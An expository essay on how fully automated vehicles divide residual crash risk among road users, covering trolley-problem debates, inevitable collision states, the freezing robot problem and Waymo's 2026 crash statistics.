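# How Fully Automated Vehicles Should Allocate Crash Risk When Nothing Malfunctions

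## Automated driving, risk, and the question of who bears it

In a fully automated vehicle, software does all the driving and no human stands by to take over. The software chooses the vehicle's speed and position on the road, which affect how likely a crash is and who would get hurt in it. For example, in ordinary traffic, an automated car may come up behind a cyclist while a lorry runs alongside in the next lane. The car can pass, but moving further from the cyclist brings it closer to the lorry. Nothing has malfunctioned, nobody has made a mistake, and there will probably be no crash. Still, the cyclist may swerve round a pothole or the lorry may drift, and the car's position affects who is more exposed to each of those events. The car could also hang back, but that would delay its passenger and leave a slow vehicle in the way of the traffic behind.

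A road user is anyone on or beside the road who can be hurt, including the car's passenger, a lorry driver, a cyclist or someone walking on the pavement. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists count as vulnerable road users because they have no protective shell.

Engineers sort driving automation into the six levels of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an industry standard that runs from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. In the earlier wording given in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a Level 4 system handles certain kinds of driving even if a human ignores its request to intervene, and a Level 5 system handles every condition a human driver could manage. At either level, the software and the people who wrote it choose between the two gaps.

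### Risk as probability times harm

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean an unwanted event, its cause, or its chance of happening. In formal risk analysis, risk is the chance of the event multiplied by the size of the loss. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, by the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2016), gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which comes to one expected death. For road traffic, risk is the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause.

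The harm differs from one party to the next, even within a single collision. When the front of one car hits the driver's door of another, the people behind that door usually come off worse, and a cyclist comes off worse against almost anything. So each road user has a separate risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm runs on a scale where death counts as 100. A collision with the car costs the cyclist 50. A collision with the lorry costs the car's passenger 20 and the lorry driver 1. With the car midway between the two, each collision has a probability of 2 in a million per pass. Nearer the lorry, the cyclist's falls to 1 in a million and the lorry's rises to 4. The risks, in millionths, are then:

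| Position of the car | Cyclist | Passenger | Lorry driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 2 × 50 = 100 | 2 × 20 = 40 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 142 |
| Nearer the lorry | 1 × 50 = 50 | 4 × 20 = 80 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 134 |

Moving over raises the overall chance of a collision from 4 to 5 in a million but lowers the total risk. It also halves the cyclist's risk and doubles the passenger's. A driving decision's risk allocation is the way it divides risk among the people it affects, and a risk transfer is a decision that lowers one person's risk by raising another's. Software that only avoided collisions would stay in the middle, while software that minimised total risk would move over. Philosophers and engineers disagree about the principles that determine which it should do.

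The effect also appears in simulation. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ran 683 traffic scenarios with planning software that could minimise either the automated car's own risk or an average of its own and everyone else's. Minimising the average instead of the car's own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered each other road user's risk by 8.4 to 22.3%. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so these percentages may not hold on real streets.

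### Perfect hardware and perfect sensing

Cars also crash without facing a choice between two gaps, as when a camera fails, a bug delays the brakes, or the system mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014), the book chapter that gave the question its present form, sets these failures aside by assuming a computer-controlled car with "failure-free hardware and perfect sensing". Driving this car at a reasonable speed would still carry some risk, because nobody can know what other people will do and no car stops instantly.

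Residual risk is the risk that remains when hardware, software and sensing all work as intended. Assuming that they do is useful because it excludes every problem that a repair could fix. If a faulty sensor sends a car into a cyclist, the remedy is a better sensor, and nobody needs a theory of fairness to ask for one. But if the car passes the cyclist at 90 centimetres because its designers wanted 120 between the car and a lorry on the other side, somebody chose that gap or a formula that produced it, and a better sensor would not change it.

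For this to work, "perfect sensing" must mean only that the car has accurate data on where the cyclist is and how fast she is moving, not that it can predict what she will do two seconds later. Goodall makes this distinction slightly less clear by counting it as a perceptual error when the car misjudges whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb or just standing there. But no sensor could detect an intention that the pedestrian has yet to form.

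No vehicle on the road meets the assumption that nothing malfunctions. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in the United States, announced two recalls in November 2026 that together covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In May, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), had acknowledged the recall of 3,791 Waymo driving systems whose software might slow the car for standing water and then drive into it.

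The second November recall is harder to classify. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo treated the problem as one that a software update could fix, and finished the update on November 6. But if the obstruction hid the officer from the car, even flawless sensors would have missed the officer. Real crashes often mix malfunction and residual risk, which are harder to separate in crash records than in the idealisation.

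### Accepting risk, then apportioning it

Goodall describes two decisions for the idealised car. The vehicle, or its programmer in advance, must first decide how much risk to accept for itself and for the vehicles around it. If the risk is acceptable, it must then decide how to divide that risk among the people affected. His examples are taking a curve at a given speed, crossing the centre line to pass a cyclist, and, in the only emergency of the three, side-swiping a neighbouring car to escape a runaway truck.

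In practice, designers usually have to make the two decisions together. When the car in the table moves towards the lorry, both the total risk and each party's share of it change, so designers cannot settle the total first and the shares later. Whether a total of 134 is acceptable may depend on how much of it falls on the cyclist, who gains nothing from the car's trip.

In much of the chapter, Goodall answers people who doubted that automated driving involves ethical decisions. Some expected that automated cars would never be at fault. Goodall replies that a car should also protect the people whose mistake caused the crash. Others thought it was enough to obey the law. Goodall responds with an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a branch lies across the lane. A sensible driver checks for oncoming traffic and crosses the double yellow line, while a car that follows the law to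 the letter waits for someone to clear the branch. Still others argued that human drivers rarely make ethical decisions, so software need not either. Goodall answers that drivers make them often, without noticing, for instance when they speed or cross a yellow line to give a cyclist room. He argues that any activity that moves risk from one person to another involves ethics.

The objection he calls perhaps the strongest is that automation will save lives overall, so research that slows it down leads to more deaths. He replies that total deaths could fall while deaths among cyclists rise, which society might refuse to accept. He adds that the safety benefit was still speculative, since in 2014 no automated car had driven far enough to demonstrate it. This second reply is now dated, since Waymo says, according to Claims Journal, that its cars outperform comparable human benchmarks and drastically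 reduce crashes with injuries. The reply about cyclists does not depend on mileage, so it is unaffected.

More recently, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) examines overtaking a cyclist as a case in its own right. It notes that official test scenarios, such as another car cutting in, are ethically easy because everyone gains when the automated vehicle responds well, whereas overtaking involves conflicting interests. The researchers showed 18 specialists a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, with double yellow lines on the road and the opposite lane empty. The specialists consistently put safety first and were flexible about the rule against crossing the lines. Twelve of them were academics, and the researchers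 began recruiting through their own professional networks, so the results are a guide to expert opinion rather than to what the public would accept.

### The trolley problem and its critics

For years the public discussion centred on the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967: a runaway tram is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In one car version, software must choose between hitting a child who has run out in front of a tunnel and swerving into the tunnel entrance, which would kill the car's occupant. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) did much to make such cases prominent, describing cars that must "choose between two evils". The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had already complained, in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*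 (2015), that journalists, regulators and academics asked him "who to kill" more than any other question.

In his 2016 paper, Goodall sees some use in these cases. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Software that maximises overall safety will always hit the rider with the helmet, which many people would find unfair, so the case exposes a flaw in the rule. But Goodall objects to using the trolley problem as the main model of the subject. It allows only two options, whereas the car at the tunnel could also swerve as far as the wall permits and hope that the child gets clear. It treats outcomes as fixed, but real ones vary with things as arbitrary as age (a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old). It also assumes perfect knowledge, when a real car might estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead,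 a 70% chance that she will run out, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Finally, such dilemmas are rare. Most drivers will never be in a fatal collision, let alone one that leaves time to reflect, so a critic who shows that the trolley problem is far-fetched can seem to have discredited the ethics of automated driving altogether.

Goodall proposes looking instead at small decisions, such as where to drive in the lane or how much room to give a pedestrian. Each carries a little risk, and once software repeats the same decision across a fleet, any imbalance in risk shows up in actual crashes. Over ten million passes, none of which is a dilemma, the midway position in the table produces about 20 collisions with cyclists and 20 with lorries, while the other position produces about 10 and 40.

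Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, goes further and argues that the emergency dilemma does not arise. A swerve sharp enough to miss something within the car's stopping distance risks a loss of control, so braking in a straight line is always the least risky response. Davnall limits the argument to imminent collisions that involve only one vehicle, so it does not cover the case of the cyclist and the lorry, where no collision is imminent and more than one vehicle is involved.

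In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) argues against critics that trolley cases are useful even if they never happen. He compares them to the ideal gas law. No gas is ideal, but the law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in many real gases. Similarly, an artificial case can show which features of an action matter morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated car brakes, the skidding motorcycle will kill the pedestrians; if the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him and save them. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks that is too demanding, and infers that something else matters too, such as the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

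To the point about uncertainty he answers with the standard theory of choice under risk, which picks the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

Here each ωᵢ is a way the world might be (the cyclist swerves or keeps going straight), cr(ωᵢ) is the car's degree of belief in it, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what would then happen. Trolley cases help only with u, but the formula can't be calculated without it. The 50, 20 and 1 in the table are rough values for u. Injury records could improve these values, but would not show whether harm to a passenger who chose the ride should count the same as harm to a cyclist who did not.

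Keeling concedes that the critics' objection is decisive against algorithms that take trolley cases as inputs, which assume that the car knows how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive. Like Goodall, he keeps the trolley problem as a test of proposed rules. Lawlor (2022) also defends the method and holds that many of its critics misunderstand it.

It is still disputed whether values worked out for outcomes that are certain also hold for risky ones. Davnall denies that the two can be separated, arguing that a city deciding on a stadium is deciding how much to spend on the builders' safety, not trading a builder's life for some sport. In a survey reported in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed 1,807 people in Germany an automated car between two other road users and let them slide it from side to side. The middle position gave the lowest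 chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people accepted a higher chance of a crash to move the car away from the vehicle with more occupants, and they moved it about as far when they had to imagine themselves inside. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

People in the earlier trolley surveys wanted to ride in cars that protected them whatever the harm to others, and Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic under risk than under certainty. If so, designers could not simply apply judgments about trolley cases to ordinary driving. But the comparison is loose because it sets answers to different questions side by side. The German participants said where a car should drive, while people in the trolley surveys became selfish when asked which car they would want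 for themselves. Those same surveys also found approval for cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives.

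## Why a faultless automated vehicle can still crash

If a car with failure-free hardware and perfect sensing never crashed, there would be no residual risk to divide, and better engineering would eventually settle the whole subject. Goodall's argument that some risk always remains, filled out with results from robotics, rests on four premises:

1. Stopping takes time.
2. Within that time, other road users can move into the vehicle's path.
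3. Even perfect sensors do not reveal what people intend, and they cannot see past an occlusion, which is an object, such as a parked van, that hides part of the scene.
4. A vehicle that ruled out every collision other people could cause would be unable to take part in normal traffic.

It follows that any vehicle in normal traffic accepts some chance of a collision, however good its engineering.

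In support of the first premise, Goodall notes that at 100 km/h a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry about eight. If they brake evenly, the car travels about 40 metres in that time and the lorry about 110. In three seconds, a pedestrian walking at an ordinary pace covers about four metres, which is more than the width of a lane. A cyclist riding a metre from the car's side could swerve into it in far less time. To be truly safe, the car would have to predict accurately how everyone nearby will move throughout its stopping time, which Goodall thinks is impossible when vehicles travel so close together.

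The first three premises are hard to dispute, but someone could accept them all and reply that the car should stay out of any situation in which another person's move could cause a crash. So the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which roboticists have studied in some detail.

### Inevitable collision states

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) introduced the term in its title for the states such a car would have to avoid. A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit something whatever trajectory it follows, where a trajectory is a path and the speed at each point on it. LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a large wall, where neither braking nor steering can prevent a collision.

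Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, writes the definition in symbols. A state s is an inevitable collision state if and only if

∀π, ∃t ∈ [0, ∞) such that π(s, t) is in collision

Here π is any trajectory the vehicle can take, and π(s, t) is the state it reaches at time t after starting from s. The time of the collision and the obstacle hit may differ between trajectories. For example, the vehicle might hit the wall if it brakes and a tree if it swerves.

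Fraichard explains the idea with a robot inside a rubbish compactor, where one plate moves steadily towards the other. Suppose the plate will reach the robot in six seconds and the robot needs two seconds to get out. If it hasn't started to leave after four seconds, it cannot avoid being hit, even though the plate is still two seconds away. The robot therefore has to finish computing its escape within those four seconds. It also has to look far enough ahead to cover both the decision and the escape, because a planner that looked only one second ahead would detect the collision too late.

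Being able to avoid each obstacle separately is not enough either. Fraichard adds a second plate behind the first, slightly to one side, and finds positions from which the robot could dodge either plate alone but not both. The car between the cyclist and the lorry has a similar problem. It can move towards the lorry if the cyclist swerves, or towards the cyclist if the lorry drifts, but it may have nowhere to go if both happen at once.

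Like Goodall, Fraichard assumes that nothing malfunctions. If the vehicle also had a complete forecast of everyone's movements and enough time to compute, it could avoid inevitable collision states. He cites earlier work on robots that did this. But on a real road the vehicle has to make its own forecast, and he describes three ways to do so.

A deterministic forecast gives each road user a single expected path, so safety is guaranteed only while everyone follows theirs. A conservative forecast covers every position that each person could reach. Someone who can run at 3 metres per second could be anywhere within 3 metres after one second and anywhere within 15 metres after five. These zones grow until they cover the whole road, so every trajectory eventually enters one. Every state then counts as an inevitable collision state, and the planner finds no safe path. A probabilistic forecast gives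 the likelihood of each position, so the vehicle can choose the trajectory with the lowest collision risk, but it cannot rule out a collision.

Fraichard concludes that nobody can guarantee absolute safety among moving obstacles whose behaviour is uncertain. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, agree in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that no action can protect a car closely surrounded by other cars.

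These results concern guarantees, and a car that cannot be guaranteed safe may still never crash. The conservative forecast also allows for pedestrians who act as though they want to be hit, so it sets a stricter standard than anyone would apply to a human driver. The mathematics alone therefore shows that the risk is above zero, but not that it is large enough to matter. Goodall's examples are more persuasive evidence that the risk matters because they require only ordinary inattention.

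### The boxed-in car and the flying pass

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated car waiting at a red light, surrounded by queued vehicles, while a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. The car has complete information about its surroundings and reacts almost instantly. It still cannot avoid a collision, although it may be able to reduce the impact.

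The car is stationary, so its own stopping time is zero and the danger comes entirely from the time the lorry needs to stop. Joining the queue was not a mistake, because the lorry could still have stopped at that point. The collision became inevitable only when the lorry driver failed to brake in time. A car could rule out this kind of crash only by never waiting in a queue. It can make such a crash less likely, for instance by leaving room to pull forward, but other people can still put it into an inevitable collision state.

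An automated car stopped in a queue can sometimes move out of the way when it detects a lorry coming up too fast, if there is a gap. But many vehicles that approach a queue too fast are not going to hit it. In a flying pass, for example, a driver heads for a stopped queue at high speed and moves into a separate turning lane at the last moment. In the early 2000s the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted ordinary drivers' cars with sensors and recorders and looked for near-crashes in the data. Flying passes often looked the same as near-crashes, so the researchers had to check video of the driver's face for signs of alarm.

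In his chapter, Goodall infers that an automated car programmed to prioritise safety would have to evade many such manoeuvres every day, which he calls "both impractical and dangerous". But a car that ignored all of them would occasionally be in the way of a driver who really had not seen the queue. Any rule for when to react must therefore trade false alarms against missed dangers.

Newer sensors and better models of driver behaviour should improve the trade-off but cannot remove it. An indicator light or a slight drift towards the turning lane is useful evidence, but two vehicles can have the same position and speed at a given moment while one driver is planning to turn and the other is looking at a phone. Even seeing the driver's face would not always help, because someone who has not noticed the queue can look as calm as someone who means to go round it.

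### The freezing robot problem

A robot that must avoid every possible collision tends to stop moving. Once its surroundings become complicated enough, its planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

It would be natural to blame poor prediction. A simple forecast assumes that each person will keep walking at the same velocity, with an error that grows at every step, so after a few seconds the areas where people might be have merged into a barrier. Better forecasts would shrink those areas. But in his Caltech thesis, Trautman proved that the problem remains even when the planner has everyone's exact future path. He scored each path the robot might take by its length plus penalties for collisions, with low scores being better. When the paths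 of all n people are known, the expected score reduces to

J(r) = c(r, z₁, …, zₙ)

Here r is the robot's path, z₁ to zₙ are the paths the people will take, and c is the score. The floor has a fixed area and each person uses up some of it, so as n grows, the score of even the best available path worsens without limit. Uncertainty about where people will go can only make the score worse.

The proof assumes that people will follow the same paths whatever the robot does, but real people make room. Two friends walking side by side will usually let someone through, but a planner that does not allow for this sends the robot all the way round them. In one of Trautman's trials, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

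*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested a planner that modelled people as cooperating to avoid collisions. In 488 runs over about three months, a robot had to cross six metres of crowded floor in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. At close to one person per square metre, this planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and one that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot on every run and probably influenced the crowd, so the comparison between planners is more reliable than the figures for any one of them.

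Cars have some advantages over a cafeteria robot because lanes, signals and rules of priority settle many conflicts before anyone has to negotiate. But drivers still rely on cooperation when they join a busy motorway, where somebody usually has to ease off to let them in. An automated car that never counted on this might wait a long time at the end of the slip road. Relying on cooperation prevents this freezing but creates a residual risk of a crash if the other driver is not looking, and part of that risk falls on the other driver.

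In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff and colleagues found that a robot moving through a crowd would have to stop and wait too often if it avoided every inevitable collision state. They therefore let it proceed when the estimated probability of a collision is acceptable.

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, describe a milder form of the problem, in which an automated vehicle creeps across an intersection and can slow traffic without ever stopping. They cite an earlier study in which robots' performance became three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, before the robots froze. They attribute the problem to robots misjudging how willing people are to make room. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian meet at a doorway wide enough for both. If the robot predicts the pedestrian's path first and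 then plans its own, it expects no space and dodges needlessly. If it plans both paths together but assumes that the pedestrian's willingness to give way is fixed, it expects her to slow down and then dash through, and it plans a similarly aggressive move. When the planner lets that willingness change as the two approach each other, both get through together. Sun and colleagues call this single case anecdotal, but it shows that misjudging a pedestrian's willingness to give way can make a robot either too cautious or too aggressive.

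### Three worlds and four objections

Goodall divides the claim that automated vehicles will never crash into three scenarios. In one, the vehicles are imperfect and can crash for any of four reasons, which he takes from Fraichard and Kuffner: hardware failures, software bugs, perceptual errors and reasoning errors. The first three are malfunctions, or at least departures from perfect sensing. Reasoning errors are harder to classify. In *ERCIM News*, Fraichard dates the first crash caused by a self-driving vehicle's own bad decision to February 2016. A programmer can correct a wrong decision that comes from a flaw in the software's logic, but there may be nothing to correct if the vehicle made a reasonable prediction about another driver that turned out to be wrong.

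In the second scenario, perfect vehicles share the road with human drivers. They can avoid stationary objects but can still crash, as in the boxed-in car and flying pass examples. This mix would last a long time. Goodall cites an estimate that replacing 90% of the United States fleet would take 30 years, even if every new vehicle sold there were fully automated.

In the third scenario, all vehicles are perfect, predict one another's behaviour and communicate by radio. They would still meet animals, pedestrians and cyclists. In the United States in 2000, there were about 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists. These figures come from human driving, and an automated car that never looks away from the road would surely prevent many such crashes. Goodall says only that some crashes "may be unavoidable" in this scenario, which he considers neither likely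 nor near.

Automating every vehicle therefore does not fully answer the argument. It removes the distracted lorry driver, but a pedestrian can still step off the kerb. Three other obvious objections are that we could slow the vehicles down, separate them from other road users, or connect them so that they can share their planned movements.

LaValle notes that the region of inevitable collision grows dramatically with speed, and that at low enough speeds it is barely larger than the obstacles themselves. With the braking implied by Goodall's three seconds, a car at 20 km/h stops in about 0.6 seconds. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers less than two metres in that time, compared with nine metres while a car stops from 100 km/h. Far fewer people are therefore close enough to run into the slower car's path before it stops.

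A vehicle that moves slowly enough can guarantee that it will be at rest if a collision happens. Fraichard calls this passive motion safety and recommends it. The vehicle only has to check the trajectories on which it brakes. Because braking takes a limited time, the zones that other people could reach before the vehicle stops do not cover everything, so the conservative forecast becomes usable. Fraichard reports a formal proof that a mobile robot with a limited field of view can keep this guarantee among obstacles whose future behaviour is completely unknown. If everything that moved kept it, there would be no collisions.

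Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, thinks it reasonable to assume that people are also trying to avoid collisions. But they may be unable to stop in time, like the lorry driver at the red light. The boxed-in car meets the passive standard because it is already at rest, and the lorry still hits it. A car that brakes to a halt on a fast road also meets the standard, even if a loaded lorry behind it needs eight seconds to stop. Fraichard mentions a stricter version, "passive friendly" safety, under which the other party must also have had time to stop or steer clear. This protects people better, but it requires assuming that they are paying attention.

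The extreme form of slowing down is not travelling at all. Goodall imagines a car that obeys Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. If the law were interpreted literally, the car might never go into gear, because leaving the driveway carries some risk of injuring someone.

Separation could keep pedestrians and cyclists out of the vehicle's path, and good enough fences could keep out most animals too. Goodall points out that a zone reserved for automated vehicles would still have debris and bad weather. The remaining risk on a fenced motorway might nevertheless be very small. Few cities could fence off their ordinary streets, though, since people need to cross them and often live on them.

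Communication between vehicles addresses the third premise. A car can broadcast its planned trajectory, which no camera could detect, and a vehicle further up the road could warn of a child hidden behind a van. If all traffic consisted of connected vehicles that kept to their announced plans, their broadcasts would come close to the complete forecast that makes Fraichard's guarantee possible. But pedestrians do not announce their plans and often have not made any, and a distracted driver cannot warn others of a mistake he has not noticed. A warning also helps only if it comes early enough. Once the lorry can no longer stop, warning the boxed-in car does not help because the car has nowhere to go.

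Each of these measures can reduce the risk, and some combinations might make it tiny. But some risk is unavoidable only if vehicles travel at a useful speed and share roads with people whose movements they cannot fully predict, and both conditions are choices. A town could greatly reduce crash risk by limiting every vehicle to 10 km/h, or eliminate it by banning vehicles. Most places accept some risk because they want the benefits of faster travel on shared streets.

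### From remaining risk to allocated risk

A vehicle allocates residual risk among people only if it has more than one trajectory available and those trajectories put different people at risk, or the same people at different levels of risk. Residual risk can exist without anyone allocating it, as when a tree might fall on any car that passes.

Road vehicles usually meet both conditions. Goodall contrasts them with vehicles on guided tracks, such as trains, which can avoid collisions in only one dimension, by speeding up or slowing down. A car can also move sideways, for example closer to a lorry to give a cyclist more room.

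He adapts an example from the psychologist Gary Marcus in which an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past, which will probably cause a severe crash with the bus but avoids a crash if the bus swings back in time. The first option puts all the harm on the car's occupants. The other two also expose the people on the bus, and squeezing past leaves more to chance than hitting the bus head-on.

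The car was already distributing risk before the bus veered. Driving close to the centre line left it less room to escape the bus, and driving close to the edge would have brought it nearer to anyone walking there. Software has to position the car somewhere on the road even if it never calculates anybody's risk, so leaving ethics out of the code does not avoid allocating risk. Goodall adds that a human driver could decide on the spot how to crash, whereas the automated car would follow logic its programmers wrote months or years earlier.

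## How much crash risk remains in practice and in simulation

Measuring the remaining risk requires both the number of crashes and the distance driven. Companies in the United States must report their automated vehicles' crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

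### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes on those miles, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars were in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. They had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

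Those percentages correspond to 55 fewer serious crashes and 841 fewer injury crashes. About 183 injury crashes remained, of which about 3 were serious. That is one injury crash per 1.5 million miles and one serious crash per 90 million. In June 2026 Waymo said its fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, so at the same rate it would be in nearly three injury crashes a week. Many other collisions were trivial. Excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mph.

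Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. A 95% Poisson interval around a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Waymo makes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles.

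The injury crashes that remain are a different mix from those of human drivers:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
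| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| All other types (by subtraction) | 55 | 19 | about 65% |

Intersection crashes make up 8% of Waymo's total, compared with about 39% of the total expected from human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's total, compared with 17%. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were involved in 24 of Waymo's injury crashes, or 13%, compared with 20% of those expected from human drivers. Goodall had warned that automation might reduce total deaths while increasing cyclist deaths. These figures show no sign of such a shift, though they cover injuries rather than deaths.

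### The human benchmark and its critics

To estimate how human drivers would have done, Waymo starts from police-reported crashes and annual mileage in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and excludes freeways because it has driven too little on them to compare.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company records how often its own vehicles crash, so comparing that rate with crashes per mile would make the company look up to twice as bad as it is.

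Location matters even more. Crashes are more frequent in the dense parts of a city, where a taxi service does much of its driving, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars go. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mainly because the human benchmarks differ.

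Finally, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This is a national estimate, and under-reporting may differ in Waymo's cities. Without the correction, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious crashes or for crashes in which an airbag deploys, so it probably understates the human rates for those crashes.

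None of these adjustments changes the count of 183 injury crashes, so they matter much more for the claim that automated driving is safer than for the amount of risk that is left. Waymo's rule for which crashes to include affects both. It leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records treat human drivers the same way. If a Waymo's hard braking caused two cars behind it to collide with each other, that would be a clear example of risk transfer, but the comparison would omit it.

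Outside critics have mostly questioned the choice of comparison. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that the results might look less impressive against new cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo's reply draws on research with the reinsurer Swiss Re into insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and 92% fewer than all cars, so newer cars narrow the gap only slightly. The human average also includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo can't work out a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that the cars beat human drivers but calls that "an unlivable standard" because it objects to the level of risk.

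Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, which could lower the injury count without making the driving any safer. Waymo points out that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that there were also 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. That is a good answer about the quality of the driving, but empty trips still affect how risk is distributed, because all the risk of injury then falls on people outside the car.

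*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the best independent check. IIHS researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had reported between 2021 and 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. These included 64 crashes in which a Waymo was driving with nobody at the wheel. Over about 50 million miles, this gave Waymo a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, and an injury crash rate 81% below. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own 82%, although the researchers filtered the crashes differently and covered fewer miles.

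According to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), 31 of the 64 crashes happened with nobody in the Waymo. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall 68% reduction may be an underestimate, because people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would. Reading every crash description by hand was laborious, and Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS says the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

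### Crashes into cars that are standing still

Waymo's front-to-rear category combines crashes in which its car hits the vehicle ahead with those in which its car is hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues separate them. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one vehicle in front and one behind, so human drivers should be in each position about equally often. Applying the two reductions to 50 crashes of each kind leaves 4.5 in which the Waymo hits the vehicle ahead and 30 in which it is hit from behind. If Waymo's 88 injury crashes divide in the same proportion, another vehicle ran into the Waymo in about 77 of them.

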